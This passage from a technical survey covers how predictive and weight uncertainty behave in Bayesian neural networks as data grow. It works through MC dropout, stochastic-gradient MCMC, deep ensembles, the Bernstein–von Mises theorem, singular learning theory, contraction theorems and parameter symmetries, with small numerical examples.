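The predictive variance of such a network is approximately Σzᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. The average standard deviation can therefore rise while the predictive variance falls. For example, if a network has two features with the value 1 and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the predictive variance is 0.005. If the standard deviations change to 0.02 and 0.20, and the feature values to 1 and 0.1, the average standard deviation rises to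 0.11. The predictive variance falls to 0.0008, because the more uncertain weight is multiplied by a small feature value.

Choi and colleagues found a shift of this kind in their trained networks. Penalties that disrupted the shift raised predictive uncertainty, but they also changed the size and sparsity of the features, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Is the posterior or the approximation responsible for the wider weights? If the features and the noise level were fixed, the output layer would be an ordinary linear regression, and additional data could not increase the exact posterior variance of any weight. The mean-field approximation would not produce an increase either. Minimising their training objective gives

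σᵢ² = β/(β + Σzᵢ²/v)

where v is the noise variance, β is the importance that the objective gives to the prior, and the sum runs over the training molecules. With everything else fixed, this also falls as molecules are added.

Something else must therefore have changed, most likely the features, which the network learns anew from each training set. If a feature is always close to zero, the standard deviation of its weight stays near the prior's value of 1, however many molecules there are. Stopping training before the standard deviations have settled could also contribute. Choi and colleagues suggest that the features and the output distribution adapt to each other, and they warn against treating the result as a failure of the theory of contraction. The experiment shows that the fitted weight spread can be a poor guide to how much data a network was trained on. It does not show whether the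 weight variance of the exact posterior rises or falls with more data, because they did not compute that posterior for the whole network.

### Dropout at test time

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of Gal and Ghahramani's dropout samples need not shrink with more data. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) corrected and extended the derivation. The problem appears even in a network with one weight.

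Suppose that the true slope is 2, every input x is 1 or −1, and dropout removes the input half the time. The common form of dropout doubles the surviving inputs to compensate, so the output is either 0 or 2wx. Apart from noise in the data, the expected squared error is

½(2w − 2)² + ½(2)²

which is smallest at w = 1. The fitted weight thus settles at half the true slope. Repeated passes give 0 and 2x equally often, so the outputs have a mean of x and a variance of 1. (Without the doubling, the weight settles at 2 and the outputs are the same.)

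The variance in this calculation is 1 for any number of examples n, whereas the exact posterior variance falls as 1/(1 + n).

For a sum of K weights with dropout rate p and an average target of ȳ, Verdoja and Kyrki obtain a variance of

Kp(1 − p)ȳ²/(K(1 − p) + p)²

The variance given by the formula depends on the dropout rate and the size of the network but not on n or on the noise in the data. In a test with 500 weights and 3,200 targets that averaged 10, the formula gives 0.20 at a dropout rate of 0.5. The measured variance was 0.21 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.25 when it was 10. Because the formula includes ȳ², the squared mean of the targets, adding a constant to every target changes the reported uncertainty even though the targets are no harder to learn. In a deeper network with an adjustable constant in its last layer, training on a noisy flat line removed the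 variance altogether.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged for any architecture. They admit that the example is "somewhat contrived". New data, unlike duplicates, can change the fitted weights and therefore the variance of the passes, but nothing in the method makes that variance fall at the right rate.

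The usual reply is that the dropout rate should be learned too. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) tunes it by gradient descent, with regularisation terms derived from the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. One of these terms favours higher entropy in the random on-off pattern, and this entropy is greatest at a rate of 0.5. In the one-weight example with a noise variance of 1, a rate of p worsens the fit term by about 2pn, so the best rate falls roughly as e^(−2n).

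The spread now depends on n, but it falls far too fast. After nine examples the variance is below one millionth, while the exact posterior variance is 0.1. The numbers would differ in a real network, where many units share one rate. Still, the example shows why Osband and colleagues describe learned rates as an improvement without a guarantee about the error relative to exact inference.

Practical reports are consistent with this. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that each layer's dropout rate must be tuned to the data set and its size. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that mutual information estimates from dropout fell within a narrow range. Such estimates may be good enough to rank inputs but not to measure the network's uncertainty about any one of them.

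### Stochastic-gradient MCMC

HMC needs the whole training set for every leapfrog step. Stochastic-gradient MCMC instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch and usually leaves out the accept-or-reject step. Izmailov and colleagues point out that both shortcuts bias the distribution of the samples. The simplest version of stochastic-gradient MCMC, Langevin dynamics, moves the weights at each update by ε/2 times the estimated gradient of the log posterior and adds Gaussian noise with variance ε.

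The variance of the samples depends on the step size and the batch size as well as on the posterior. In the one-weight model with nine examples, the exact posterior variance is 0.1. With full gradients and ε = 0.1, the samples have a variance of 0.13. If each update uses a single example, and the nine observations have a variance of 1, the variance of the samples rises to 0.40. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers it to 0.12, but the chain then moves more slowly and needs more updates.

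SWAG, a related method, fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary stochastic gradient descent passes through at a constant learning rate. The learning rate strongly affects the width of this Gaussian. Jordahn and colleagues chose this rate, and the prior variance for their Laplace approximation, by performance on held-out data.

### Deep ensembles: seeds or data?

A deep ensemble places equal probability on each of its trained networks and none anywhere else. Its members differ only because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. (Members that share their early training differ even less.)

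In the one-weight model, the training loss has only one minimum, and every seed leads to it. The ensemble's variance is therefore zero for every n, even though the posterior variance is ½ after a single example. The ensemble bounds on Bengio's proposal assume that training a network amounts to drawing a sample from the posterior, and this model is a counterexample to that assumption.

Osband and colleagues describe a modification that does produce posterior samples in linear regression. Each member trains on targets with fresh noise added, and its weights are pulled towards a random draw from the prior, w̃, instead of towards zero. In the one-weight model, the fitted weight is then (Σỹᵢ + w̃)/(1 + n), where ỹᵢ are the noisy targets. The numerator contains n + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1, so the variance of the weight is (n + 1)/(1 + n)² = 1/(1 + n), which is the true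 posterior variance. The proof does not extend to nonlinear networks.

For an ordinary ensemble, it helps to separate two reasons why a prediction might have come out differently. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, apply the law of total variance to a trained network's prediction h:

Var(h) = Var(E[h | data]) + E[Var(h | data)]

Var(E[h | data]) measures how much the prediction, averaged over seeds, would change with a different training sample. E[Var(h | data)] measures how much the prediction changes from seed to seed with the training sample fixed. Disagreement within an ensemble estimates the second quantity. If the data variance is 1 and the seed variance is 4, averaging ten networks reduces the variance of the prediction from 5 to 1.4, since only the seed part shrinks. The members still disagree with a variance of 4, which overstates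 the variance of the averaged prediction and does not estimate the data part.

The identity needs no special assumptions. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the average error from imperfect training is the same for every training sample, and in 2023 they added a note that this assumption is too restrictive in practice.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measured both the part due to data and the part due to seeds for classifiers, using mutual information instead of variance. Jain and Bates used a form of the bootstrap, a statistical method, in which they randomly reweighted each training set several times and trained an ensemble on each version. The data part was 0.21 times the seed part on CIFAR-10, 0.50 on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), 0.55 on 900 images of skin lesions and 0.42 on news articles. Ordinary ensembles gave 83% to 94% of the seed part.

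These ratios probably overstate the influence of the data. Averaging only B networks per version leaves some seed variation in the averages, and the same reasoning as for variances suggests that this adds about 1/B to the ratio. The corrected ratio would be roughly 0.11 for CIFAR-10, which used ten networks, and about 0.25 for ImageNet, which used four. So most of the measured uncertainty on all four tasks came from the seeds.

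Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimate that approaches the Bayesian mutual information as n grows. Their experiments are convincing about which part is larger, but the link to the posterior is weaker. The proof assumes a correct model with identifiable weights and training that finds the best fit. Under those conditions the seeds would make no difference, as in the one-weight model. But in the experiments seeds dominate, which suggests that these networks are far from meeting those conditions. Jain and Bates also say that correct specification and identifiability look tenuous for deep networks.

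### How close do the cheaper methods come?

Izmailov and colleagues compared several of these methods with their HMC samples on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Test accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Total variation distance from HMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One HMC chain (against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
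| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single conventionally trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The deep ensemble, which many people do not regard as Bayesian, came closer to HMC than variational inference did, and about as close as Langevin dynamics. Every method was further from HMC on corrupted images, where the distance was 0.22 for the deep ensemble and 0.245 for variational inference.

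This comparison uses only the averaged predictions, which don't show how far the sampled networks disagree. A method could therefore match HMC perfectly on these measures and still have the wrong predictive variance. The table shows which methods are good substitutes for HMC when predicting a label, but it is only indirect evidence about the spread of their sampled networks' predictions.

### Sampling in 2026

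Sampling now takes much less computing time than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that it has become a practical alternative to optimisation-based methods. They favour training several networks independently, then running a Markov chain from each. They report that the sampling takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. On a small regression task, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

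Their survey of recent results includes image classifiers with 11 million, 22 million and 73 million weights, and a version of the language model Llama 3 in which researchers sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights. The sampled classifiers assigned higher probability to the correct answers than ensembles or weight averaging did. Sampling also made Llama 3 better at detecting unfamiliar text, but slightly worse at predicting English. Making predictions can still take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because every sample needs its own pass through the network.

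Jordahn and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about modelling the posterior around each member of an ensemble. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of data set and architecture, and fitted SWAG or last-layer Laplace approximations around the members. With 10 or 20 members, plain ensembles usually predicted better on ordinary test data. The two findings are compatible because Jordahn and colleagues fitted Gaussians, whereas Sommer and Rügamer advocate actual sampling. Both findings are based on predictive scores, and a better score doesn't establish that the samples have the right spread.

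Sommer and Rügamer write that "no one can guarantee convergence in practice" for large Bayesian networks on a realistic budget, and they call sampling an approximate method. They consider diagnostics on both the weights and the predictions unreliable. Checks on the weights are uninformative when many settings give the same function, and checks on the predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly similar. They regard better diagnostics as an open problem.

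Starting the chains from trained networks also brings back the problem of functions A and B. If training finds their two regions equally often and the chains never cross between them, pooling the chains with equal weight gives a predictive variance of 0.25 instead of 0.09, even if each chain samples its own region accurately. Running the chains longer corrects this only if they run long enough to cross, and adding more chains doesn't correct it because their starting points come from the same training procedure.

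## Why should the spread shrink as data grow, and when does the proof apply?

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the variance of exact posterior samples falls as 1/n, where n is the number of data points, if the model can reproduce the true process and has a fixed number of identifiable weights. Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions. In some networks, the predictive variance still falls as 1/n for a different reason, but the weight variance need not fall at all. If the network grows along with the data, the predictive variance can fall much more slowly or not at all.

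### A weak result for every model

One result needs almost no conditions. Take the law of total variance for a weight w, before and after one more observation y:

Var(w | D) = E[Var(w | D, y)] + Var(E[w | D, y])

The last term cannot be negative, so under the model, the expected variance after the next observation is at most the current variance. The same is true if we replace the weight with a prediction.

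This holds only on average, and a single surprising observation can widen the posterior. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, with a uniform prior. After nine tails the posterior variance is 0.0069. A tenth tail lowers it to 0.0059, but a head raises it to 0.0107. The result also gives no rate of decrease, and it allows the variance to stay the same forever.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

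To get a rate, we need the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about a weight. For a single weight it is

I(w) = E[(∂ log p(y | x, w)/∂w)²]

where the average runs over inputs x and over the outcomes y that the model with weight w would generate. Under mild conditions it also equals minus the average second derivative, so it is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. In the one-weight model at x = 1, the derivative is y − w, which is just the noise, and I = 1. For d weights, I is a d × d matrix whose entry for each pair of weights is the average product of their two derivatives.

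Let w₀ be the true weights and ŵ the maximum-likelihood estimate, the setting that makes the training data most probable. The theorem states that the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on ŵ, with covariance I(w₀)⁻¹/n. Choi and colleagues write it as

‖p(w | D) − N(ŵ, I(w₀)⁻¹/n)‖ → 0

where the bars denote total variation distance.

The variance shrinks as 1/n because each example adds curvature to the log posterior, which is the log prior plus one log-likelihood term per example. Each log-likelihood term contributes a curvature of about I(w₀), so near the peak the total is about nI(w₀), and a Gaussian with that curvature has variance 1/(nI(w₀)). The prior's contribution stays fixed as n grows, so its effect becomes negligible, like the 1 in 1/(1 + n). The posterior also gets closer to a Gaussian, because at a distance of 1/√n from the peak the cubic terms add up to roughly n × (1/√n)³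 = 1/√n, which goes to zero.

For a fair coin the Fisher information is 4, so the theorem predicts a posterior variance of 0.0025 after 100 tosses. The exact value after 50 heads and 50 tails is 0.0024.

The estimate ŵ also varies from one training set to another, with approximately the same covariance, I(w₀)⁻¹/n. So the posterior is about as wide as the estimate's typical error. This is the best justification for reading the spread as a measure of ignorance, and it depends on the theorem's conditions.

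### Which conditions does a neural network break?

Apart from some smoothness, the theorem has four main conditions:

- Some setting of the weights, w₀, reproduces the true process exactly.
- The weights are identifiable. No other setting gives the same predictions as w₀, and the Fisher matrix is positive definite, so a small step in any direction in weight space affects the likelihood.
- The number of weights stays fixed as n grows.
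- The prior has positive density around w₀.

The proof requires the prior to have positive density at the true weight. The usual Gaussian priors meet this condition because their density is positive everywhere. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 would fail it if the true weight were 2. In the one-weight model, the posterior would then concentrate near 1 with a variance of about 1/n², much smaller than under a Gaussian prior.

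No network is likely to reproduce a real process exactly, and a posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer. But even if some setting of the weights did match the process, the weights would not be identifiable. Swapping hidden units gives separate copies of the same solution, which are fairly harmless because the posterior can still be close to a Gaussian around each one. Continuous changes to the weights that leave every prediction the same are a more serious problem. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes no prediction. Each such unit adds a direction along which the likelihood is flat, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. Rügamer points out that the usual argument for 1/n contraction of the weights therefore fails.

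The theorem assumes a fixed number of weights, but in practice people train larger networks when they have more data. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, showed that the theorem can still hold as d grows if n is much larger than d². The best earlier result required n to be much larger than d³. Even under the d² condition, a network with 11 million weights would need far more than 100 trillion examples. Katsevich's result also covers only generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, and multinomial data.

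### A network with two weights

The smallest example of the problem is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn:

y = abx + noise

Let every x equal 1 and let the noise have variance 1. The derivative of the prediction is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. The Fisher matrix therefore has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so the matrix has rank one unless both weights are zero. The data give information about the product ab but none about how that product is split between the two weights.

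Suppose the true value of ab is 1. As n grows, the posterior concentrates around the curve ab = 1, which includes (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1), rather than around a single point. The variance of ab, which is also the predictive variance at x = 1, falls as 1/n.

By contrast, if each individual weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1, the posterior variance of a rises from 1 with no data to 1.43 with unlimited data. (For a true product c > 0, the limit is cK₁(c)/K₀(c), where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions.) Some of this variance comes from the curve having two branches, but samples from the positive branch alone would still have a variance of 0.23.

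This doesn't contradict the weak result, which concerns averages over everything the model considers possible. Reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged, so the posterior mean of a is zero whatever the data. The last term in the law of total variance is therefore always zero, and the expected posterior variance of a stays at exactly 1 however much data there are. For a particular true product, the posterior variance can end above or below that average. Its limit is above 1 if the true product is 1, and 0.41 if it is 0.1.

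If the true product is zero, the curve becomes the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. The posterior then does gather at the point where they cross, but slowly. The variance of each weight falls roughly as 2/ln n and is still above 0.1 after a million examples.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop singular learning theory for models of this kind. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, calls a case regular if a single setting of the weights minimises the expected loss and the loss curves upwards there in every direction. Every other case is singular, including neural networks and most other models used in machine learning.

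The theory replaces the number of weights with a quantity called the learning coefficient, λ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains λ using the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

In a regular model the loss is quadratic near its minimum, so each of the d weights must lie within a distance of order √ε from its value at the minimum. The volume of good settings is then proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In the network with two weights and a true product of 1, the good settings form a strip along the curve with a width of order √ε. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = ½, which is less than d/2 = 1.

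The volume also determines how fast the model learns. With n examples, the posterior covers roughly the settings whose expected loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and these have a prior probability of about n^(−λ). The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of p(D), therefore contains a term λ log n. One more example raises this term by about λ/n. This increase is the average generalization error, the gap between the model's expected loss on new data and the lowest loss it could reach:

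generalization error ≈ λ/n

A regular model with d weights and n examples has an error of d/(2n). With 1,000 examples, the network with two weights has an error of 0.0005, the same as a regular model with one weight and half that of a regular model with two.

### What replaces d in the predictive variance?

To see how large the predictive variance is in a regular model, let g(x) be the gradient of the mean prediction with respect to the weights. Small changes in the weights change the prediction by approximately g(x)·(w − w₀), so the predictive variance at x is gᵀΣg, where Σ = I⁻¹/n is the posterior covariance. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher matrix is I = E[ggᵀ]/σ². Averaging over inputs gives

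E[gᵀΣg] = trace(Σ E[ggᵀ]) = σ² trace(I⁻¹I)/n = dσ²/n

because the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is d for a d × d identity matrix. Ten weights, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1 give an average of 0.01. Individual inputs can lie well above or below this.

For a singular model the Fisher matrix has no inverse, so this derivation fails at the first step. Watanabe works instead with the functional variance, which is the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the training points:

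V = Σ Var[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)]

With Gaussian noise, V is approximately the summed predictive variance divided by σ². This is because changing a prediction by a small amount δ changes the log-likelihood of that point by about δ times the residual, divided by σ², and squared residuals average about σ². The average of V approaches d in a regular model and 2ν in a singular one, where ν is another constant, the singular fluctuation.

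Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, proved the corresponding result for the predictions themselves. For the ordinary posterior, the theorem gives these averages over training sets when n is large:

| | Regular model | Singular model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average predictive variance at the training inputs | dσ²/n | 2νσ²/n |
| Average squared error of the posterior mean prediction | dσ²/n | 2λσ²/n |

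In a regular model, the variance of the networks' predictions equals the squared error of their average prediction. In a singular model, both still fall as 1/n, but they are equal only if ν = λ. Otherwise, the variance is ν/λ times the squared error, even with exact samples, unlimited data and a correct model.

λ and ν are equal in some singular models. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2011) proves that λ = ν = g/2 when the loss near the truth behaves like a sum of squares of g separate products of weights. The network with two weights and a true product of zero has g = 1, so its average predictive variance is about σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n. The paper also gives the example y = ax² + b tanh(cx), which has g = 2 when all three true weights are zero. The theorem does not cover y = ax + b tanh(cx), because tanh(cx) is almost proportional to x when c is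 small, so the two terms can have almost the same effect on y.

One can estimate ν from posterior samples by computing the variance of the log-likelihood at each training point, summing these variances, and halving the result. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) equates the sum with the variance of the total log-likelihood, but the two generally differ. In the one-weight model, for example, the sum tends to 1 while the variance of the total tends to ½.

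### When does the singular theory apply?

Watanabe's regression theorem assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, that some setting of the weights gives the true function, and that predictions are an analytic function of the weights. A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point. Networks with tanh units satisfy this last assumption, but ReLU networks do not, because each unit has a kink at zero. In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) proved, without the algebraic methods, a bound on the free energy of deep ReLU networks that holds even when the networks have more layers than they need. The result concerns prediction error and does not give the networks' predictive variance.

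Watanabe extended the theory to some models that do not contain the true distribution. If such a model is also singular, the results need an additional condition that may not hold. Watanabe described λ and ν in such cases as unknown constants.

Even when the theory applies, the constants are hard to find. Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that exact values of λ are available for particular singular models, but that there is no general method for finding them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

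*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives exact values of λ for many networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. At a typical true function, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of independent continuous symmetries. It can be lower at special functions. For example, y = ba²x² has two weights and one symmetry, so λ is ½ when the true function is nonzero, but it is ¼ when the true function is zero. The constant in front of 1/n therefore depends on the unknown true function as well as on the architecture.

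For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It uses Langevin dynamics to sample near the trained weights and measures how much higher the average training loss is across the samples than at the trained weights. A penalty keeps the samples nearby, so the estimate describes one region of the posterior and depends on the sampler's settings. The method estimates λ, which governs the error, but not ν, which governs the disagreement.

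### When the network grows with the data

All of these limits hold the network fixed while n goes to infinity. A simple model shows what can happen if the network grows with n. Its inputs fall into d categories, each with its own weight, and the prior variance of each weight and the noise variance are both 1. If n examples are spread evenly across the categories, each weight receives n/d of them, so the predictive variance is 1/(1 + n/d).

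| Examples (n) | 10 weights | √n weights | n/10 weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.091 |

The three models are identical at n = 100. For any fixed d, the variance eventually falls as d/n. But if a modeller adds a category for every ten new examples, d grows with n and the model never gets closer to that limit.

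Modern networks are often even further from it. An image classifier with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images has 220 weights per image. For a regression model of that size, the formula dσ²/n would give an average predictive variance of 220σ². That is impossible even in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where the average variance at the training inputs is always below σ². The formula describes a limit that such a model has not approached. Singular learning theory allows a smaller constant than d, but it also assumes a fixed model and doesn't establish how large n must be.

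### Contraction theorems for Bayesian neural networks

Other theorems let the network grow and measure contraction in the space of functions, which avoids the identifiability problem. A posterior contracts at rate εₙ if the probability it gives to functions much further than εₙ from the true function f₀ goes to zero. These theorems assume that f₀ has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has.

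Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved such a theorem for ordinary dense networks with independent Gaussian priors, the most common choice in practice. For a function of k inputs, the rate is

εₙ = n^(−β/(2β + k))

times a power of log n. Apart from the logarithms, no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. Kong and Kim cut off the networks' outputs at a known bound, so the predictive variance, averaged over inputs, must also go to zero.

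Variance is a squared quantity, so the rate to compare with 1/n is εₙ². With β = 2 and 10 inputs, εₙ² falls as n^(−2/7), and halving it takes about 11 times as much data, compared with twice as much at a rate of 1/n. The rate improves if the true function is built up from simpler steps. If each step has smoothness 2 and takes only two inputs, εₙ² falls as n^(−2/3), and halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data.

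The slower rate matches the growth of the network. In the theorem, the depth increases as log n and the width as n^(k/(2(2β + k))). The number of weights is roughly the square of the width, so it grows as n^(k/(2β + k)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Substituting this for d in dσ²/n gives n^(−2β/(2β + k)), which is εₙ². This is only a heuristic, since the regular formula doesn't strictly apply, but it shows how the rate can be 1/n for a fixed network and slower for a growing one.

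Earlier theorems reached similar rates with less common priors. In 2018, Polson and Ročková used spike-and-slab priors, which set many weights to exactly zero. Castillo and Egels later used heavy-tailed priors, which make very large weights fairly likely. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) extends the results for sparse networks to functions whose smoothness differs between directions.

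In the theorems of Polson and Ročková, Castillo and Egels, and Kong and Kim, the prior or the architecture depends on n. A researcher who collects more data must therefore change the model, so the theorems do not describe a single posterior that narrows as examples arrive. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) removes this dependence for networks with one hidden layer and functions with β of at most 1. Its prior covers networks of every width at once, so it can stay the same for all n.

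| Theorem | Prior on the weights | Network | Posterior | Same prior for all n? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polson and Ročková | Spike-and-slab | Deep, sparse | Ordinary | No |
| Kong and Kim | Gaussian and many others | Deep, dense | Ordinary | No |
| Castillo and Egels | Heavy-tailed | Deep | Fractional | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Uniform, Gaussian or Student t | One hidden layer, random width | Fractional | Yes |

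A fractional posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which makes the proofs easier but widens the distribution. In the one-weight model its variance is 1/(1 + ηn), so with η = ½ and 99 examples it is 0.02 instead of 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues also clip the sampled functions at a level they estimate from the data. Without clipping, the posterior mean may not exist under some heavy-tailed priors, and then the predictive variance does not exist either.

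Contraction theorems also establish less than Bernstein–von Mises does. They limit how far the posterior extends from the truth, but they don't show that its width matches the actual error. A posterior could satisfy them and still be far too narrow around a function some distance from f₀, as long as that distance shrinks at the required rate. The limit applies to distance averaged over inputs like those in the training data, and it includes constants that are usually unknown.

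None of these results predicts the rate for a particular trained network. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) derive the 1/n rate for Bayesian linear regression. They suggest that singular learning theory may explain what happens in deep networks, but acknowledge that they have no formal theory to predict the rates they measured.

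## Why can the weights stay uncertain when the function is known?

Training data affect the posterior over the weights only through the function that the network computes. If several settings of the weights give the same function, no amount of data can change their relative probabilities. The weights can therefore keep a large variance after the predictive variance has gone to zero.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

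f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

The neuron attached to x₁ has an output weight of 1, and the neuron attached to x₂ has an output weight of −1. If the two neurons trade places, along with all their connections, f stays the same. Suppose unlimited data have determined f, and the posterior gives each arrangement a probability of ½. Each neuron's output weight is then 1 in half of the samples and −1 in the other half, so it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. But every sampled network computes f, so the predictive variance is 0 for every input.

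The mean of the weights is no more useful here than their variance, because a network with the average output weights, 0 and 0, predicts 0 for every input.

### Three changes that leave the function alone

Swapping neurons within a layer is the simplest such change. A layer with M neurons has M! arrangements, so a layer with five has 120. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry for every layer whose neurons all use the same activation function.

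Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by reciprocal factors gives a continuous curve of weight settings that compute the same function, like the curve ab = 1 for the network with two weights. Transformers have more of this freedom. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged if the inverse cancels it in the other. Zhao and colleagues describe this invertible matrix as having the dimension of the keys, so a head with 64-dimensional keys has 64 × 64 = 4,096 directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

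Splitting a neuron requires more neurons than the function needs. For example, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights both equal 1 can be replaced by two neurons, one with both weights equal to 0.6 and the other with both equal to 0.8. For a positive input x, the two contribute 0.36x and 0.64x, which add up to x. In general, a copy that contributes a fraction c of the original neuron's output has the original weights multiplied by √c, and these fractions sum to 1.

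| Change | Example | Needs surplus neurons? | Does a Gaussian prior favour some versions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping | Output weights (1, −1) become (−1, 1) | No | No |
| Rescaling | Incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) become (2, ½) | No | Yes |
| Splitting | One neuron (1, 1) becomes two, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8) | Yes | No |

The usual Gaussian prior depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling changes this sum, but swapping does not, and neither does splitting, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

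ReLU networks have other redundancies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them for networks with one hidden layer. For example, two surplus neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other exactly, whatever those weights are.

### With exactly enough neurons

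Rügamer worked out what the posterior looks like when the function is known. The analysis covers networks with p inputs, one hidden layer of M ReLU neurons, no biases and a Gaussian prior. The true function comes from a network of the same kind with M* neurons, none of them redundant.

Suppose first that M = M*. According to Rügamer, the posterior then contracts to M! equally probable points as n grows. Each point is a rearrangement of w*, the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give the true function. To find the variance that remains, collect the p incoming weights and the one outgoing weight of neuron m into a vector ωₘ. The variances of all the weights, added together, come to

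trace Cov(w) = Σ‖ωₘ* − ω̄*‖²

where ω̄* is the average of the true neurons' vectors. The total measures how much the neurons differ from one another, and it does not depend on n. In the example at the start, the vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and their average is (½, ½, 0). Each has a squared distance of 1.5 from the average, so the total variance is 3. The two output weights account for 2 of this, and the four incoming weights for ¼ each.

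Rügamer notes that a deep ensemble has a limit of the same form, since each training run should end at one of the arrangements. This assumes that every run finds the best fit, but some runs in the accompanying experiments did not. With five neurons and 2,048 examples, the separately trained networks had a root-mean-square error of 0.244, against 0.203 after posterior sampling. With ten neurons, the two errors were almost equal.

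The prior favors one scaling of a neuron's weights but does not rule out the others, so the weights stay uncertain even when the function is known. If the incoming weights have squared length A and the outgoing weights have squared length B, multiplying the first by s and dividing the second by s leaves the function unchanged but makes the total squared length s²A + B/s². This total is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the posterior along the curve of rescaled weights peaks at that balanced setting, with some width around it. In the network with two weights and a true product of 1, a prior variance of 1 makes the prior density at (2, ½) about a third of that at (1, 1). The likelihood is the same at both points, so the posterior ratio is also about a third for any n. This is why samples from the positive branch alone kept a variance of 0.23.

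A result from Kobialka and colleagues shows that the problem is general. Let the prior variance be τ², let L be the negative log-likelihood, and let layer l have dₗ weights, Wₗ. Integration by parts gives

E[Wₗ · ∇L] + E‖Wₗ‖²/τ² = dₗ

where the gradient is with respect to Wₗ. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any one layer by a positive factor multiplies the output by that factor, so the first term is the same for every layer. Subtracting the equations for two neighbouring layers leaves

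E‖W₁‖² − E‖W₂‖² = τ²(d₁ − d₂)

With five inputs, five hidden neurons and a prior variance of 1, the right-hand side is 25 − 5 = 20 for every n. The left-hand side would be 0 at w* and its rearrangements, so a posterior with a fixed Gaussian prior can't contract to those points alone. The M! points are a reasonable approximation if the prior variance is small compared with the squares of the true weights. Otherwise, rescaling adds to the remaining variance.

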